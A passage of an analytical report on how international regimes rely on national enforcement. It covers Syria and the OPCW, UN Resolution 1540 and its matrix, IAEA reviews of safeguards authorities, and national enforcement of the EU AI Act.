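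The 2021 decision allowed Syria to regain its rights only after completing all three measures from 2020. In late May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them, and Abdulghany also notes that it had not fully met the original condition. However, in November 2025 members had used the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) to let the Council decide in the light of "any progress made" rather than require all three measures.

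There was a good case for restoring the rights anyway. Members had imposed the sanction because of Assad's refusals, and his successors were opening sites that he had hidden. The successors also lacked the money and expertise to find and destroy everything quickly, so insisting on the original condition could have punished them for years for Assad's deceit. But the decision weakened the link between a member's rights and a complete declaration, and it gave up some leverage before OPCW teams had visited most of the suspected sites.

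The remaining work depends heavily on outside help. Members decided to fund most of the OPCW's activities in Syria through voluntary contributions rather than its regular budget. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, October 2026) reported that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

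## 2004 to 2026: Resolution 1540 and the survey of national laws

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which required every state to legislate, whichever treaties it had joined. This duty was broader than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applied only to states that had chosen to join.

According to the 1540 Committee's *Summary record of the 69th meeting* (2016), the American ambassador Samantha Power named three events behind the resolution: the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea with the help of companies in several countries, some of which barely controlled such exports.

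The resolution's main duties are in its first three paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 forbids states to support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, such as missiles.
- Paragraph 2 requires laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing.
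- Paragraph 3 requires controls on the materials from which people could make the weapons. States must account for the materials, secure and physically protect them, police their borders, and control exports and goods that pass through on the way to another country.

The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines a non-state actor as any person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The term therefore covers brokers who want only money as well as terrorists.

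The resolution is vague about which materials states must control. It refers to items covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national control lists. Asada (2021) objects that, among the treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a list of such items. The arrangements appear to be export control groups with limited membership, and a national list exists only where a government already controls exports. The definition therefore gives little guidance to a government that has no controls yet.

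In 2004 India, Pakistan and other states also disputed the Council's right to impose these duties, objecting that a body of 15 states, including five nuclear powers with a veto, was legislating for the rest of the world. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding on all UN members. The objection was practical as well as one of principle, because a government that had no part in writing a rule may put little effort into enforcing it. But a treaty could have taken years to negotiate, and the countries most useful to smugglers might not have joined. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, with Pakistan voting in favour. Paragraph 5 preserved states' existing treaty rights and the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.

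### How the matrix works

The 1540 Committee, on which all Council members sit, has used the 1540 matrix since 2005 to organise what it knows about each country's laws. An early version had 382 fields per state, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012). The Committee revised the template in 2013 and 2017 to reduce the number of fields.

A small Group of Experts drafts each matrix, mainly from the state's reports to the Committee. The experts add other official information, such as published laws and government submissions to international organisations. The Committee then sends the draft to the state, which can comment and supply any laws missing from the draft. Once the two agree on the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and publishes it with the state's consent.

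Most rows name one activity or control, such as manufacturing a weapon or licensing exports. The left half of the row is for the legal basis and the right half for enforcement and penalties. Each half has separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so a row can contain up to six marks. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* defines them as follows:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The Committee has found evidence of a relevant measure |
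| ? | The laws cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant |
| NA | The field does not apply, because the state has specified in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
| Blank | The Committee has too little information to enter an X or a question mark |

An X in the Committee's matrix does not mean that the state has fully met the obligation. The Committee describes the matrix as a reference tool for dialogue and technical assistance, and says that it does not measure compliance.

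### Export licensing in Bhutan

In Bhutan's matrix, which the 1540 Committee (2020) approved that December, all six fields in the row for "licensing provisions and authority" are blank. A reader cannot tell from the blanks whether Bhutan has no system for licensing exports of sensitive goods or has one that the experts did not find. If Bhutan sent the Committee a suitable regulation, the experts could replace the blanks with an X.

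Nearby rows give some context:

| Control | Legal basis | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Border control against trafficking | X | X |
| Export control legislation | ? | ? |
| Export licensing | Blank | Blank |
| Lists of controlled goods | Blank | Blank |
| Control of goods in transit | X | Blank |

For export control legislation, the experts cited one section of Bhutan's Customs Act of 2017 and two sections of the customs regulations. They entered question marks because they were not satisfied that these provisions were complete or directly relevant. Bhutan had last reported to the Committee in 2013, so the experts must have learned of the 2017 act from another source. The matrix can therefore be more up to date than a state's own reports.

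The entries for prohibitions on weapons are much fuller. The row for manufacture has an X in all six fields. The experts cited Bhutan's constitution, its code of procedure and the laws by which it ratified the three main weapons treaties as a legal basis. For enforcement they cited its penal code, which provides for life imprisonment for producing weapons of mass destruction without a proper licence.

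A field in the matrix can contain an X even when its legal basis has a gap. All three of Bhutan's legal fields for the financing of weapons contain an X. The legal basis includes two counter-terrorism conventions, and the experts noted beside one of them that it covers "only terrorist intent". Resolution 1540 contains no such limit, and a member of a network like Khan's could argue that the motive was profit. The matrix also gives no date on which Bhutan joined that convention.

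The enforcement half of the matrix also mostly covers written law, so a country could receive an X for enforcement without ever having enforced the law in question. Bhutan's entries, for example, cite penalties, powers of search and seizure, and the agencies responsible, but no inspections, refused exports or prosecutions.

### What the reviews found

The Committee carries out a comprehensive review every few years. By April 2016, 176 of the 193 UN members had submitted at least one report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). Their matrices had 332 fields each for the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3, or 64,076 in total. The Committee had recorded measures in 30,632 of them, which is 48%. The share varied considerably by obligation and type of weapon:

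| Obligation | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions on non-state actors | 61% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
| Accounting, security and physical protection | 53% | 40% | 27% | 42% |
| Border and export controls | 44% | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| All fields | 51% | 50% | 42% | 48% |

A government can add a prohibition to its penal code with a single amendment, whereas export controls require a licensing office, trained customs officers and an up-to-date list of controlled goods. This probably explains much of the difference between the first row and the others. The Committee recorded a legal basis for export licensing of nuclear materials in 114 states, chemical materials in 112 and biological materials in 83. Only 60 states had some form of catch-all control, which lets officials stop unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapon.

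Enforcement measures were usually rarer than laws. The widest gap was in nuclear accounting, where 179 states had a legal basis for tracking the production of nuclear materials but only 108 had a corresponding enforcement measure. The Committee explained that most of the 179 were counted because they had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. About 70 governments had therefore promised to keep accounts but had no recorded means of punishing a company that failed to keep them.

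The regional differences were even larger, with Western European and similar states having 85% of the possible measures and African states 28%. But the matrix does not adjust for a country's industry, and many of the countries with low shares had little nuclear material or chemical production to control. The Committee found that regions that used less nuclear energy also had fewer measures for nuclear materials. Some blanks in the matrix are therefore less alarming, but blanks for trade controls still matter because smugglers can send goods through a country that doesn't produce them.

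In December 2016 the Council responded with Resolution 2325, which called on states to strengthen their controls and report on time, and on others to give them more help (United Nations, 2016). The Committee's next comprehensive review, in 2022, again found significant progress. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) still described full implementation as "a long-term task". By then 185 states had reported and eight had not.

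### Whether the resolution changed national laws

The number of recorded laws rose after 2004. The number of states that reported laws on the manufacture and production of nuclear materials grew from 32 in 2006 to 71 in 2009 and more than 120 in 2011 (UN Security Council, 2011). Across all the fields for paragraphs 2 and 3 of the resolution, the average state had 93 recorded measures in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016.

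These figures do not show that the resolution caused the increase. The Committee was also getting better at finding laws, and some of the measures it added by 2016 came from laws already in force before 2010. Other measures disappeared between the two counts, although governments seldom repeal laws against weapons of mass destruction. The Committee attributed some of the losses to a stricter reading of the same legislation. Other bodies were also pressing for new laws in those years, including the OPCW, which had begun a campaign for national legislation in 2003.

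Gibson and Shirazyan (2012), in *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, used national reports and matrices to study how far states apply their controls to acts committed abroad. Research based on these records can reveal gaps in national laws, but it cannot separate the effect of the resolution from that of other pressures or show whether states enforce their laws.

The Committee's figures allow a rough comparison between duties that other international rules also impose and duties that rest mainly on the resolution:

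| Recorded legal measure | States in 2011 | States in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons | 115 | 146 |
| Controls on financing illicit nuclear trade | 33 | 109 |
| Ban on means of delivering nuclear weapons | 40 | 41 |
| Controls on brokers of nuclear materials | 74 | 65 |
| Ban on transporting chemical weapons | 50 | 106 |

The NPT already required most states to forgo nuclear weapons, and the number that banned non-state actors from making them rose substantially. The financing controls came mainly from laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, which many governments had passed to meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. By contrast, neither the nuclear treaties nor the counter-terrorism conventions cover the means of delivering nuclear weapons, and the number of states that banned these barely changed. The number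 of states with controls on brokers fell.

This pattern suggests that the resolution achieves most when another body is asking for the same law. The ban on transporting chemical weapons is an exception. The number of states with such a ban more than doubled, although the Committee says that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require it. The evidence for any independent effect of the resolution is weak, because there are so few comparisons and the experts changed how they read the laws. The figures are even weaker evidence about enforcement, since they do not include licences refused, shipments seized or people convicted.

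### Preparations for the 2027 review

The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. In December 2025, the Committee agreed on how to conduct it and then began updating the matrices. It asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

The Group of Experts, which has to do most of this work, should have nine members but had only six in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Each expert would have to update about 32 of the 193 matrices, instead of about 21 with a full group. Before the 2016 review, updating and publishing the matrices took from 2014 to April 2016. Cuts to UN staff have also slowed translation.

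The Committee had no chair in March because Council members had not agreed on who should lead the Council's committees that year. The United States wants the Committee to supervise its experts less closely, while Russia insists that they work under the Committee's strict direction. Any Committee member can block the experts' proposals, and in November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. In 2025 the Committee could not agree on an annual programme of work, even after revising the draft six times. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat, told UNODA that the 2026 programme passed after a single draft, which had deliberately avoided contentious subjects.

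### Co-operation without inspection

Supporters of a co-operative survey argue that governments will describe their weaknesses more openly if nobody uses the answers against them. At the 2016 consultations, Russia said that blacklists were incompatible with the resolution's ideals of co-operation. It also rejected as coercion a proposed list of basic measures that every state would have to take within a set period. OPCW members have accepted a similar list, the seven initial measures, but they joined the Convention voluntarily.

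The co-operative approach has led nearly every state to report at least once, including many that would probably have refused an inspection. The 1540 Committee's *2016 Comprehensive Review* (2016) reports that the Committee had made 21 visits to states by mid-2016, all by invitation, and that some led directly to a national report or a plan for new measures. The share of possible measures recorded for African states rose by ten percentage points between 2011 and 2016, while the Committee was working more closely with them and with the African Union. Outreach may have helped, but states that started with few measures also had the most room to improve.

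But many states have reported only rarely. Of the 430 reports that the Committee had received by April 2016, 331 dated from before 2009, and 63 states had sent only one. Liberia's most recent report dates from 2013.

Help also does not always reach the states that need it most. The Committee matches requests for assistance with offers from other governments and organisations. Between 2011 and 2016 it received only 14 requests, although these drew 45 positive responses. In 2025 it had received five new requests by November, while 46 states and 20 organisations were offering help. Bhutan's matrix has many blanks but records no request for assistance. A ministry with too few lawyers to draft an export control act may also struggle to write a detailed request for help.

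Critics can argue that a survey without inspections or penalties rewards governments for laws that exist only on paper. A government that copies a model statute gets the same X in the survey as one that trains its customs officers and prosecutes smugglers, and spends much less. Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a country's trade controls, and that how well the controls worked in practice mattered equally.

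This criticism is largely right about enforcement, but it understates the value of showing lawyers and donors where laws are missing. Even without inspectors, the Committee could learn more by asking each state how many licences it had refused and how many violations it had prosecuted. Governments could inflate these numbers, but the experts would at least have reason to question a country that reported none after ten years.

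Independent researchers have tried to assess enforcement. The Peddling Peril Index, produced by the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, ranks about 200 countries and territories on their controls over trade in sensitive goods, and scores enforcement separately from legislation. The institute does not need a government's consent to publish a low score, but it too depends largely on public information, and a country whose officials never look for smuggling may have few known cases.

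The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, relies even more heavily on national measures. Its Article IV obliges each member to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory, but the Convention has no inspectorate to check whether members have done so. This may be one reason why the 2016 review found that only 52 states had a recorded legal basis for tracking the production of biological materials, half the number for chemicals. CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), a report on talks about strengthening the Convention, describes an argument that routine international visits to laboratories and plants would give governments more reason to keep their records accurate and their controls rigorous, because inspectors might compare a declaration with the site. In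 the draft text at the August 2025 talks, the section on national measures was the shortest and mostly encouraged members to do more.

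## 2004 to 2026: assessing the regulators themselves

The 1540 Committee can record that a country has a law on nuclear accounting, but it has no routine contact with the people who keep the accounts. The IAEA deals with them constantly, and in 2014 it was receiving around 700,000 lines of accounting data a year, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The IAEA can therefore judge a safeguards authority by its work as well as by the law that created it.

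### What the IAEA looks for

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) groups the problems it finds with these authorities into four areas: the information they send, the access they arrange for inspectors, the technical quality of the national accounting system, and their co-operation and logistical support.

Most of the evidence is a by-product of ordinary safeguards work. IAEA staff in Vienna know when each report arrived and check whether its figures agree with one another and with other sources. In an example from the agency's 2014 document, they compare the depleted uranium a state reports with a directory of the world's radiotherapy centres, whose equipment may contain it. A country that has several such centres but reports no depleted uranium may have overlooked the material in their equipment.

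Inspectors' field measurements also help show how well a national authority supervises operators. If they show that an operator's figures are biased year after year, the authority has either failed to notice the bias or failed to make the operator correct it.

Access is harder to quantify. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, suggest 13 points to check, such as whether inspectors can travel to a plant without delay, have a crane operator when they need one, and take their notes away with them. The IAEA could grade each point on a four-step scale, from a practice worth recommending to other states to one that makes safeguards less effective. Cooley and Moran advise against adding the grades into a national score. A country that is slow to issue visas could get the same total as one that keeps a room locked, and neither could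 learn from the total what to change.

Some obstacles are also outside an authority's control, since other parts of the government usually decide on visas and customs clearance.

### The findings for 2019

The IAEA found problems in all four areas in 2019:

| Area | Findings |
|---|---|
| Information | 23 states sent none of the declarations due under their Additional Protocols, and 18 sent theirs very late |
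| Access | Three states kept inspectors out of parts of declared facilities, and five others did not provide access, equipment or services in time |
| Technical quality | In 20 states with nuclear facilities, the authority had limited ability to validate operators' data; 21 facility accounts showed bias, poor measurement or poor accounting |
| Co-operation | The IAEA needed extra effort to get answers or support from 21 states |

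The figure of 20 states is the most directly relevant to how far an outside body can rely on a national regulator. An authority that cannot check an operator's figures does little more than forward them, even if it has a good law and reports on time. The IAEA then receives a national report that nobody in the country has independently verified.

In the 21 facility accounts, MUF or other measures of discrepancy were too large to be normal measurement error, or showed a persistent trend. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted material. But inspectors would find it harder to recognise a real loss at a plant whose figures are already known to be wrong.

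The three states that restricted access had told the IAEA that the closed areas held no nuclear material. Inspectors wanted to enter because they could not confirm this from outside. One state resolved the matter during the year and the other two made progress.

The IAEA also looked for the causes of weak performance. Some states had no safeguards authority, and others had one that lacked legal powers, staff, technical skills or independence from the operators it supervised. In about a quarter of states, including ten with nuclear facilities, national law did not cover all safeguards matters. Many states with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. A quarter of the states with this protocol had no contact who answered the IAEA's enquiries.

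Progress in recent years had been "only modest". In 2019 the IAEA began helping 19 states individually that had not yet sent their first inventory report or their first declarations under the Additional Protocol. By the time of the April 2020 report, two of them had sent one of the missing documents.

The public can see little of this. Each year the IAEA asks its Board to release only the report's opening statement and its background. In the report for 2019, these took up roughly the first 21 of more than 90 pages. The background includes a short section on difficulties, but the detailed findings on authorities are in the restricted part and are known because the website Arms Control Law posted a copy. Even the restricted chapter on authorities mostly gives numbers of states without naming them.

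No comparable figures for later years appear to be public. In June 2026 Australia asked the Board to release the same two parts of the report for 2025 (*Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026). The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna supported a partial release and called on states to deal with "delay or omission of reporting", so at least some of the problems had persisted.

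The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) gives a less direct indication of how well authorities perform. By 2025 the IAEA had drawn its broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 states, up from 69 in 2019. It was still evaluating 63 others with an Additional Protocol, up from 62 in 2019. Cooley and Moran write that some states lack the broader conclusion because their co-operation is deficient in important areas. But the conclusion also depends on what a country may be hiding and, in Ukraine, on a war that keeps inspectors away from some of the material, so these totals cannot be used to measure the authorities' performance.

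### How the assessment changes inspections

Paragraph 81(b) of INFCIRC/153 breaks down the effectiveness of the national system, one of the criteria for inspection effort, into five matters:

- how independent the national system is from the operators;
- how far the state has put the accounting measures in paragraph 32 into practice;
- how promptly it reports;
- whether its reports agree with the IAEA's own verification;
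- the size and accuracy of MUF.

The IAEA can judge the last three from data it already holds, whereas independence is hard to assess from a distance.

The paragraph dates from a time when the IAEA planned inspections plant by plant. Under the state-level concept, the agency now plans them for the country as a whole. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains the current procedure. Staff first list the paths by which the country could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared plutonium or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how long each path would take and set a higher detection goal for short paths and for those that involve the most sensitive material. They then set targets for detecting each step on a path and choose inspections and other checks to meet them.

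The IAEA considers six factors when drawing up this plan: the country's type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the country; its nuclear industry and technical skills; the capabilities of its national accounting system; the measures the IAEA can practically use there; its co-operation; and the IAEA's past experience there. The first two largely determine what the IAEA needs to be able to detect. If a country could build centrifuges, for example, the IAEA may focus more on detecting secret production or import of uranium hexafluoride.

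According to Cooley and Moran, the quality of the national authority should not change the list of paths or the detection targets, but it can change how much work the IAEA has to do to meet those targets. If an authority cannot ensure that its data are accurate, inspectors may need to examine more records, make more measurements and stay longer than they would at a similar plant elsewhere. The IAEA usually offers training or other help at the same time. If a state refuses to improve, the Director General can inform the Board.

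A strong authority can save the IAEA some of this work. The IAEA looks at whether the authority inspects or audits plants, whether it has and uses its own instruments, and whether operators have recognised quality controls and measurements that meet international standards. It can then share inspections and equipment with the authority, as it does with Euratom. The IAEA said in 2014 that it was assessing only the quality of authorities' information, not whether they met their own national requirements.

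These savings are limited. Cooley and Moran point out that a national authority is usually part of the government, so the IAEA must assume that the authority would be complicit if the government diverted material. The IAEA's 2014 document lists using national inspection data as a possible way to save effort, but Cooley and Moran report that the IAEA had not worked out how to use an authority's records this way without making safeguards less effective.

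A national inspection is also most useful before the state sends its report, when the authority can still correct mistakes. If national and IAEA inspectors visit together, the operator has to interrupt work only once, but the authority's presence adds little to the IAEA's confidence in the figures.

### The dispute over discrimination

States with the same type of agreement expect equal treatment, but the state-level concept allows the IAEA to inspect similar plants in two countries differently. In September 2012 the General Conference, where all the IAEA's members meet, asked for a report on the concept. The IAEA delivered one in August 2013, but several governments told the Board the following month that they needed more information. The IAEA then held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014, and issued a longer document that August.

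Russia was the most prominent critic. It and other sceptical governments feared that the IAEA's staff would gain too much discretion and use it to inspect countries on the basis of their politics or of intelligence from their rivals. Two of the six factors, "co-operation" and "experience", made this fear plausible because they concern a government's conduct and might allow officials to reward friendly states.

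The IAEA replied that the list of six factors was complete, that all six rested on facts and that they excluded political considerations. Co-operation meant carrying out duties already in the safeguards agreement, such as sending complete reports on time and issuing visas to inspectors. The practice was not new, since the IAEA had told its Board in 1978 that it was analysing how effective national systems were. It would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and a committee would review every new plan. Very little of the information it used came from third parties, and it had found some of that not credible.

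The reply is convincing on the principle. When states agreed to paragraph 81(b) in 1971, they accepted that a country with a better accounting system might receive fewer inspections, so identical treatment would ignore a criterion they had chosen. The reply is less convincing on how the IAEA applies it. Each country's plan is an internal document, so a government cannot compare its own with another country's to see whether the IAEA has been consistent. Judging how "responsive" a state is to questions also leaves room for opinion.

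The IAEA has since tried to narrow that room. Between 2019 and 2023 it standardised much of the analysis, with help from experts in more than a dozen countries, including Russia. They defined a model secret plant and standard times for processing a significant quantity of material in it, so that analysts assessing different countries would start from the same assumptions. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, this allows the agency to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

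By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the new method to 45 countries. The expected number of field activities each year stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, and rose slightly in a few. This is some evidence against the fear that the IAEA would shift its inspections from favoured countries to others. But all 45 already had the broader conclusion, and the hardest cases for equal treatment are likely to be among the countries without it.

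### Advisory missions

The IAEA can also examine an authority directly if the state invites it. Since 2004 it has offered missions by its Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS), which any state with a safeguards agreement may request. The guidelines of the IAEA (2021) stress that these are not inspections. A mission usually proceeds as follows:

1. The government sends a request, ideally a year in advance, and the IAEA appoints a team leader and a co-ordinator.
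2. Six to nine months before the mission, they hold a preparatory meeting with the authority, usually in the host country, to agree on its scope and the sites to visit.
3. The authority assesses itself, describes any gaps and explains how it plans to close them. It sends the results to the IAEA with its laws and procedures at least two months before the team arrives.
4. A team of about four to seven IAEA staff and outside experts spends three to seven working days in the country. They read documents, interview officials and operators, and watch how people do the work.
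5. The team presents its findings at a final meeting and sends a draft report, normally within a month. The authority may correct facts but cannot change the recommendations.
6. The IAEA issues the final report within three months of the mission, with an action plan and deadlines agreed with the state.
7. A follow-up mission can check progress, typically two to four years later, but normally only if the state asks for one.

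Several of these rules protect the quality of the review. The team normally includes an IAEA safeguards inspector, who must come from outside the section responsible for the host country. The authority cannot negotiate the removal of an embarrassing recommendation once it has seen the draft. Watching people at work can also reveal problems that reading the law would miss, such as an official who has the right to inspect a plant but has never been trained to do it.

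But the host has considerable control over what the team sees. It chooses whether to invite a mission, agrees to the team's members and selects the organisations the team will evaluate. The IAEA initially gives the report only to the authorities concerned, the people who contributed to it and relevant IAEA staff, and the host decides whether anyone else may read it. This privacy may encourage officials to admit weaknesses, but it also prevents parliament and the press from asking why the government has ignored a recommendation.

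By October 2021 the IAEA had carried out 24 missions in 23 countries, so at most one country had received a second mission in the service's first 17 years. The IAEA could still track progress through yearly reviews, but these can take place online and may rely largely on what the authority reports about itself.

### COMPASS

A mission can identify an authority's problems without providing the staff or money to fix them. In 2020 the IAEA started COMPASS, a programme that gives selected states several years of help. Any state with a safeguards agreement can apply, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS* web page.

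The pilot phase ran from September 2020 to March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* credits it with new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven states and with better technical capabilities. A Malaysian official quoted by the IAEA called the programme "a game changer" and said it had helped her department review its regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve staff training.

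Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined the next cycle in January 2024. An ISSAS mission identifies each country's needs in law, accounting, trade controls, information systems, inspections and staffing. The IAEA and the national authority then write a work plan with deadlines and indicators, and the IAEA finds up to three partner countries with relevant experience.

Half of the programme's 16 activities in 2024 were launch events and bilateral meetings. The others included a review of Bangladesh's safeguards regulations, consultations on how Ghana's authority should write its procedures, and a mock inspection at Bangladesh's Rooppur nuclear power plant. The slow start is understandable, because the IAEA had to assess needs before it could address them, and it completed Bolivia's mission only in March 2025.

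These results show that the IAEA provided help and that governments adopted new rules, but not whether the authorities now do their job better. The IAEA could test this by comparing each country's record before and after the programme, for example how late its reports were, how many discrepancies remained open and whether its officials had begun to find operators' mistakes. It already collects most of the data it would need. So far it has monitored the programme through quarterly internal reviews, and it plans a final report and a study of long-term effects.

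COMPASS is also small compared with the problem. It has taken on 11 countries since 2020, but in 2019 the authorities in 20 states with nuclear facilities had limited ability to validate operators' data. COMPASS depends mainly on voluntary contributions, and only nine countries had given money for the 2024–2026 cycle by the time of the progress brief. One of them, Saudi Arabia, had received help in the pilot phase.

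### Peer review before Fukushima

The best-known test of whether visiting experts can recognise a weak regulator comes from nuclear safety rather than safeguards. In June 2007 an IAEA team reviewed Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) at the government's invitation. The team belonged to a separate IAEA service but used methods similar to those of an ISSAS mission. NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power.

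The team concluded that Japan had a comprehensive legal and governmental framework for nuclear safety. It considered NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency but suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly. It also wanted Japan to clarify NISA's role in relation to the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote safety guides and reviewed NISA's work.

No follow-up mission had taken place by 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power plant and knocked out its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. An IAEA team that visited soon afterwards recommended a follow-up to the 2007 review.

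In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the disaster was man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the regulators had not made TEPCO act. The commission blamed the regulators' lack of independence from the industry they were supposed to supervise, which knew more about the technology than they did. That September Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator outside the ministry, which the IAEA reviewed in 2016.

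The 2007 team had therefore examined the right issue and reached far too favourable a conclusion. It noticed that NISA's independence had a weak legal basis, but treated this as something to tidy up in the law. Unlike the IAEA team, the commission could demand documents, had months to question witnesses and knew that an accident had happened. A visit of less than a week, arranged with the regulator's co-operation, was unlikely to reveal what officials had chosen not to demand from a company. A prompt follow-up might have kept up the pressure for a clearer separation, but it might not have led anyone to ask about tsunamis.

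Reviewers are less likely to mistake good laws for good regulation if they have to grade the two separately, as the Financial Action Task Force has done since 2013 in its reviews of controls on money laundering. Its assessors rate a country's laws and institutions against 40 recommendations, and separately rate how well the country achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers and confiscating their profits. In 2022 the task force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. The effectiveness ratings can be wrong too, because they rely on assessors' judgement and on figures the country supplies. But the task force publishes its assessments, and countries with serious weaknesses may be put on a public list that makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them.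 A government therefore has more reason to act on a bad rating than on a confidential recommendation, but also more reason to hide its failures from the assessors.

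## 2024 to 2026: AI rules enforced by national regulators

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the fullest working example of AI rules that a central body and national regulators enforce together. It applies directly in all 27 member states, so parliaments do not have to copy its rules into national law. Governments still have to appoint regulators, fund them and set penalties. If a government fails, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, whose judgments are binding. The IAEA and the OPCW have no comparable power, so the AI Act is a test of national enforcement under unusually favourable conditions.

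### How the AI Act divides enforcement

The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Article 53 requires developers to document these models and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties, including evaluations, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents, for models that pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers may exceed this threshold if they accept the extra duties.

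National authorities enforce most of the rules on use. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the two kinds of authority each state needs. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit.

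In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved part of this work to Brussels. The AI Office now alone supervises companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. A model developer's own chatbot therefore usually falls to the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that another company builds on the same model falls to a national authority. An employer that uses either of them to screen applicants also falls to a national authority.

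The amendments also changed several dates:

| Rules | Apply from | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Mainly national authorities |
| Duties on general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-made content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, with four more months for older systems to mark their output | National authorities and AI Office |
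| Ban on AI-made child abuse material and sexual images made without consent (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | National authorities and AI Office |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Mainly national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | National authorities |

The act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

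The ban on sexual images is a use obligation that requires considerable judgement. It covers apps designed to make such images, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Nuclear inspectors have a numerical threshold of 8 kg, although they may disagree about whether it is the right one. The law on sexual images gives no figure for "sufficiently", so two competent regulators could test the same app and reasonably disagree.

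### Missing authorities

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In April 2026 the list of national contact points in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had final entries for five countries, provisional ones for three and blanks for the other 19. The Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu published a broader count in June, more than ten months after the deadline. Nine of the 27 member states had met the requirement by designating both kinds of authority, 12 had made some progress, and six had designated none.

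The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reached a very different conclusion, that governments had complied. Its total appears to consist largely of existing regulators of insurers, banks and dozens of kinds of product. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland alone had designated some 15 authorities. An existing regulator, such as a toy safety office, can be listed before it has any staff who can test an AI system.

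Four days after the disclosure rules took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not designated a national supervisor and that Danes had no route for complaints.

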